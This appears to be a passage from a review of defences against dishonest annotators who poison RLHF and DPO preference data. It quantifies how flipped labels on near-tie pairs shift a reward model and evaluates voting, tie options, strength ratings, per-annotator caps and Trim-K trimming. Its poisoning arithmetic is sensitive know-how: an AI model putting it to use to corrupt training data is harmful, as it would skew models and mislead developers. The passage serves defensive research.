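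Xu and colleagues report a version of this problem with ordinary errors. Wrong human labels in public datasets get mixed up with the hard pairs their method sends to people, which they say makes the errors more likely to spread through later rounds. To avoid penalising the method for this, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed the labels it contradicted, which made up 25 percent of the Anthropic data. They then treated the revised labels as the correct answers in every experiment.

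The simulated annotators gave labels that a reward model had already corrected. The accuracy figures show that the method works when human labels are clean in this sense, but they are little evidence of how it handles honest disagreement, and the researchers didn't test an attack.

*RLTHF* is also an imperfect example of the conflict. A pair counts as hard if the language model has probably mislabelled it, but people may find the same pair easy. Xu and colleagues consider it inefficient to ask people about the middle of the ranking, where they expect the language model to be right only slightly more than half the time, so they avoid doing so. However, they expect that once the reward model matches human preferences, most of the pairs it still sends to people will lack any feature that decides the choice. Many of those pairs would be near-ties.

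They argue that a lighter workload should also reduce annotators' mistakes. The savings could also pay for better checks. For the price of having a human label every pair once, a developer could collect about 17 labels on each of the selected 6 percent.

### Collecting several votes

With three votes, the majority favours the more popular answer on the clear pair 97 percent of the time. Seventeen votes would settle almost any clear pair, but on the near-tie the majority would favour the more popular answer only 66 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent takes about 270 votes. At these rates, a dataset with 7,000 clear pairs and 3,000 near-ties would need 21,000 labels for the clear pairs and 810,000 for the near-ties.

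If the developer keeps only the majority verdict, a few extra votes can even help an attacker. Suppose a campaign supplies 5 percent of all votes and always backs the less popular answer.

| Fall in the more popular answer's chance of winning | Near-tie | Clear pair |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 2.8 points | 4.5 points |
| Majority of three votes | 4.1 points | 2.9 points |

Majority voting protects clear pairs, where the campaign usually gets outvoted, but increases the damage on near-ties. A small change in p changes the probability of a three-vote majority outcome by 6p(1−p) times as much, which is six times the information formula, p(1−p). Voting therefore amplifies the campaign's effect on any pair with p below about 0.79, and does so most at an exact tie.

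The developer can avoid this by training on all three votes instead of the majority verdict. The campaign then supplies 5 percent of the labels, as it would with one vote per pair, so repeated labels don't reduce its average influence. They mainly help the auditor estimate p, which most tests of honesty require. But even 100 votes on a near-tie leave that estimate with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

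### Letting annotators say how close the choice is

A tie option makes a firm choice on a near-tie stronger evidence of an attack. Suppose 60 percent of honest annotators would mark the pair as about equal, 22 percent would choose A and 18 percent would choose B. Without the tie option, 45 percent would choose B. Each vote from an attacker who always chooses B therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by 5.6 instead of 2.2, and an auditor who knows these rates needs three votes instead of six to pass 100. The attacker could blend in by marking 60 percent of the pairs as equal, but she would then push her answer on only 40 percent of them.

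A tie option can also improve the honest data. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forcing people to choose between answers they consider tied makes the reward model misestimate how strong their preferences are. But the middle of the scale can be ambiguous. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), it covers both annotators who find the answers about equal and those who aren't sure which is better. Distinguishing unsure annotators from groups that firmly disagree still requires repeat questions, as Saravanan and colleagues showed.

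Too many ties would leave the developer with little to learn from. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward model trained only on ties could fit them by giving every answer the same score. An annotator who wants to finish quickly could also mark every pair as a tie.

Asking how strong a preference is has similar benefits and problems. On 11 percent of MultiPref's pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it, so an emphatic vote for the less popular answer on a near-tie is not necessarily suspicious. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, also warn that annotators who agree on the better answer may still give inconsistent scores. They suggest asking which of two preferences is stronger, which avoids numerical scores but requires another honest judgment.

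An auditor probably can't infer hesitation from how long an annotator took. *ResponseRank* (2025) tried response time as a measure of preference strength on MultiPref and found that it performed poorly. This may be because the annotators also had to write justifications and fill in other fields, which takes time however easy the choice is.

Strength ratings can also increase an attacker's influence. One training method that Chittepu and colleagues tested multiplies each pair's loss by preference strength. If annotators rated that strength from 1 to 3, each flip an attacker rated 3 would count three times as much as an honest label rated 1. A developer could avoid this by using strength ratings to audit annotators but not to weight their labels.

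### Leaving out near-ties

In the dataset with 3,000 near-ties and 7,000 clear pairs, each labelled once, a developer who discarded the near-ties because she couldn't verify their labels would lose 30 percent of the labels but 54 percent of the total information about reward gaps. She would also lose most of what she could learn from the labels about trade-offs between qualities.

The practical loss may be smaller than that. Chittepu and colleagues trained models on comparisons between stronger and weaker preferences, and chose these comparisons in two ways. When every original pair appeared equally often as the stronger preference, the model was best at predicting which answer won, about 8 percentage points ahead of the nearest baseline. It did better on weak preferences but worse on strong ones. When strong preferences appeared more often, the model predicted fewer winners correctly, but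 the researchers found that it wrote better answers.

A developer who mainly wants good answers might therefore lose little by giving close pairs less weight. The preference strengths in this experiment came from language models' scores, so a small difference didn't necessarily mean that people would split evenly. An overall quality rating could also miss a change in the balance between, say, warmth and brevity.

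Other methods try to give doubtful labels less weight without dropping every close pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses features such as the answers' lengths and the model's current reward gap to estimate the chance that each label is reversed. Khorasani and colleagues learn a scale for each prompt that makes training less sensitive where recorded preference strengths fit the model badly. They caution that a high scale value may reflect uncertain annotators, a difficult task, an unclear prompt or the model's own errors. A malicious label could produce the same misfit as a sincere minority view, so either could lose influence.

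### Giving each annotator a small share

Spreading the labeling over many people limits how much any one of them can shift the reward, and the developer doesn't have to judge individual labels. Suppose honest annotators choose the shorter answer half the time on the 3,000 near-ties, and one attacker always chooses it. If she labels a fifth of the dataset, she handles 600 near-ties and changes about 300 labels. The shorter answer then wins 1,800 times out of 3,000, which creates a reward gap of 0.41 if nothing else predicts the winner. If the developer limits each annotator to 100 labels, the attacker handles about 30 near-ties, changes 15 labels and creates a gap of 0.02.

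The attacker would need 20 accounts to get the original effect back. Assigning pairs at random also prevents her from choosing the ones that suit her.

Using more annotators makes each one's record too short to test. Thirty near-ties provide about 0.6 nats of evidence against an annotator who reverses her judgments, but a likelihood ratio of 100 requires 4.6 nats. The developer also has to recruit and train more people.

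### Removing the pairs where a flip could do most

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Yang and colleagues propose a defence that scores each pair by how far a flip would shift the gradient. Its Trim-K version removes the K highest-scoring pairs, where K must be at least the number of labels the attacker might have flipped.

Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and K is 500. The 500 highest scores are all 0.2, and the next highest is 0.12. Without trimming, 500 flips could shift the average gradient by at most 500 × 0.2 / 10,000, or 0.010. After trimming, they could shift it by at most 500 × 0.12 / 9,500, or 0.0063.

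Trimming also changes the result when every label is honest, because training on the remaining pairs may give a different result from training on the full dataset. Yang and colleagues give a general upper limit for this bias, which in the example is 0.016. Adding it to the 0.0063 gives 0.022, more than the 0.010 that an attacker could achieve against ordinary DPO. The general limit on the bias is always at least as large as the worst attack on ordinary DPO, so the total is never smaller than that attack, whatever numbers are chosen. The actual bias may be much smaller, and it is zero if the remaining pairs have the same average gradient as the whole dataset. Whether trimming helps therefore depends on the data, and the researchers say their bounds don't show which method is better.

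The score depends on how much the answers' features differ, so Trim-K doesn't specifically target near-ties, but the same conflict arises in another form. Halving the difference between two answers' features halves the effect of a flip, but at the same p it cuts the information in an honest label to a quarter. The pairs that Trim-K removes first are therefore often the most informative.

Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs at reduced weight. The weight of the pair ranked r among the top K is e^(−(K+1−r)/τ), where the developer chooses τ. With K = 500 and τ = 200, the highest-scoring pair keeps 8 percent of its weight and the 500th keeps over 99 percent. This preserves more honest information but lets more of an attack through.

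Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K on 160,000 pairs with 30 percent of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far each trained policy was from one trained on clean labels, using KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability. When the attacker flipped the highest-scoring pairs, which are exactly the pairs Trim-K removes, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K.

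The benefit was much smaller against an attacker who chose flips to reach a particular target policy. Here the researchers highlight versions that also penalize moving away from the starting model. With the penalty alone, the divergence was 0.130. Adding trimming reduced it to 0.118, and adding soft trimming reduced it to 0.123.

When 20 to 30 percent of the labels were flipped, the versions with the penalty stayed closer to the clean policy than ordinary DPO did across three datasets. With fewer flips, the bias from the defence could outweigh the effect of the attack. A few dishonest annotators would probably control far less than 20 percent of the labels, so Trim-K might do more harm than good against them.
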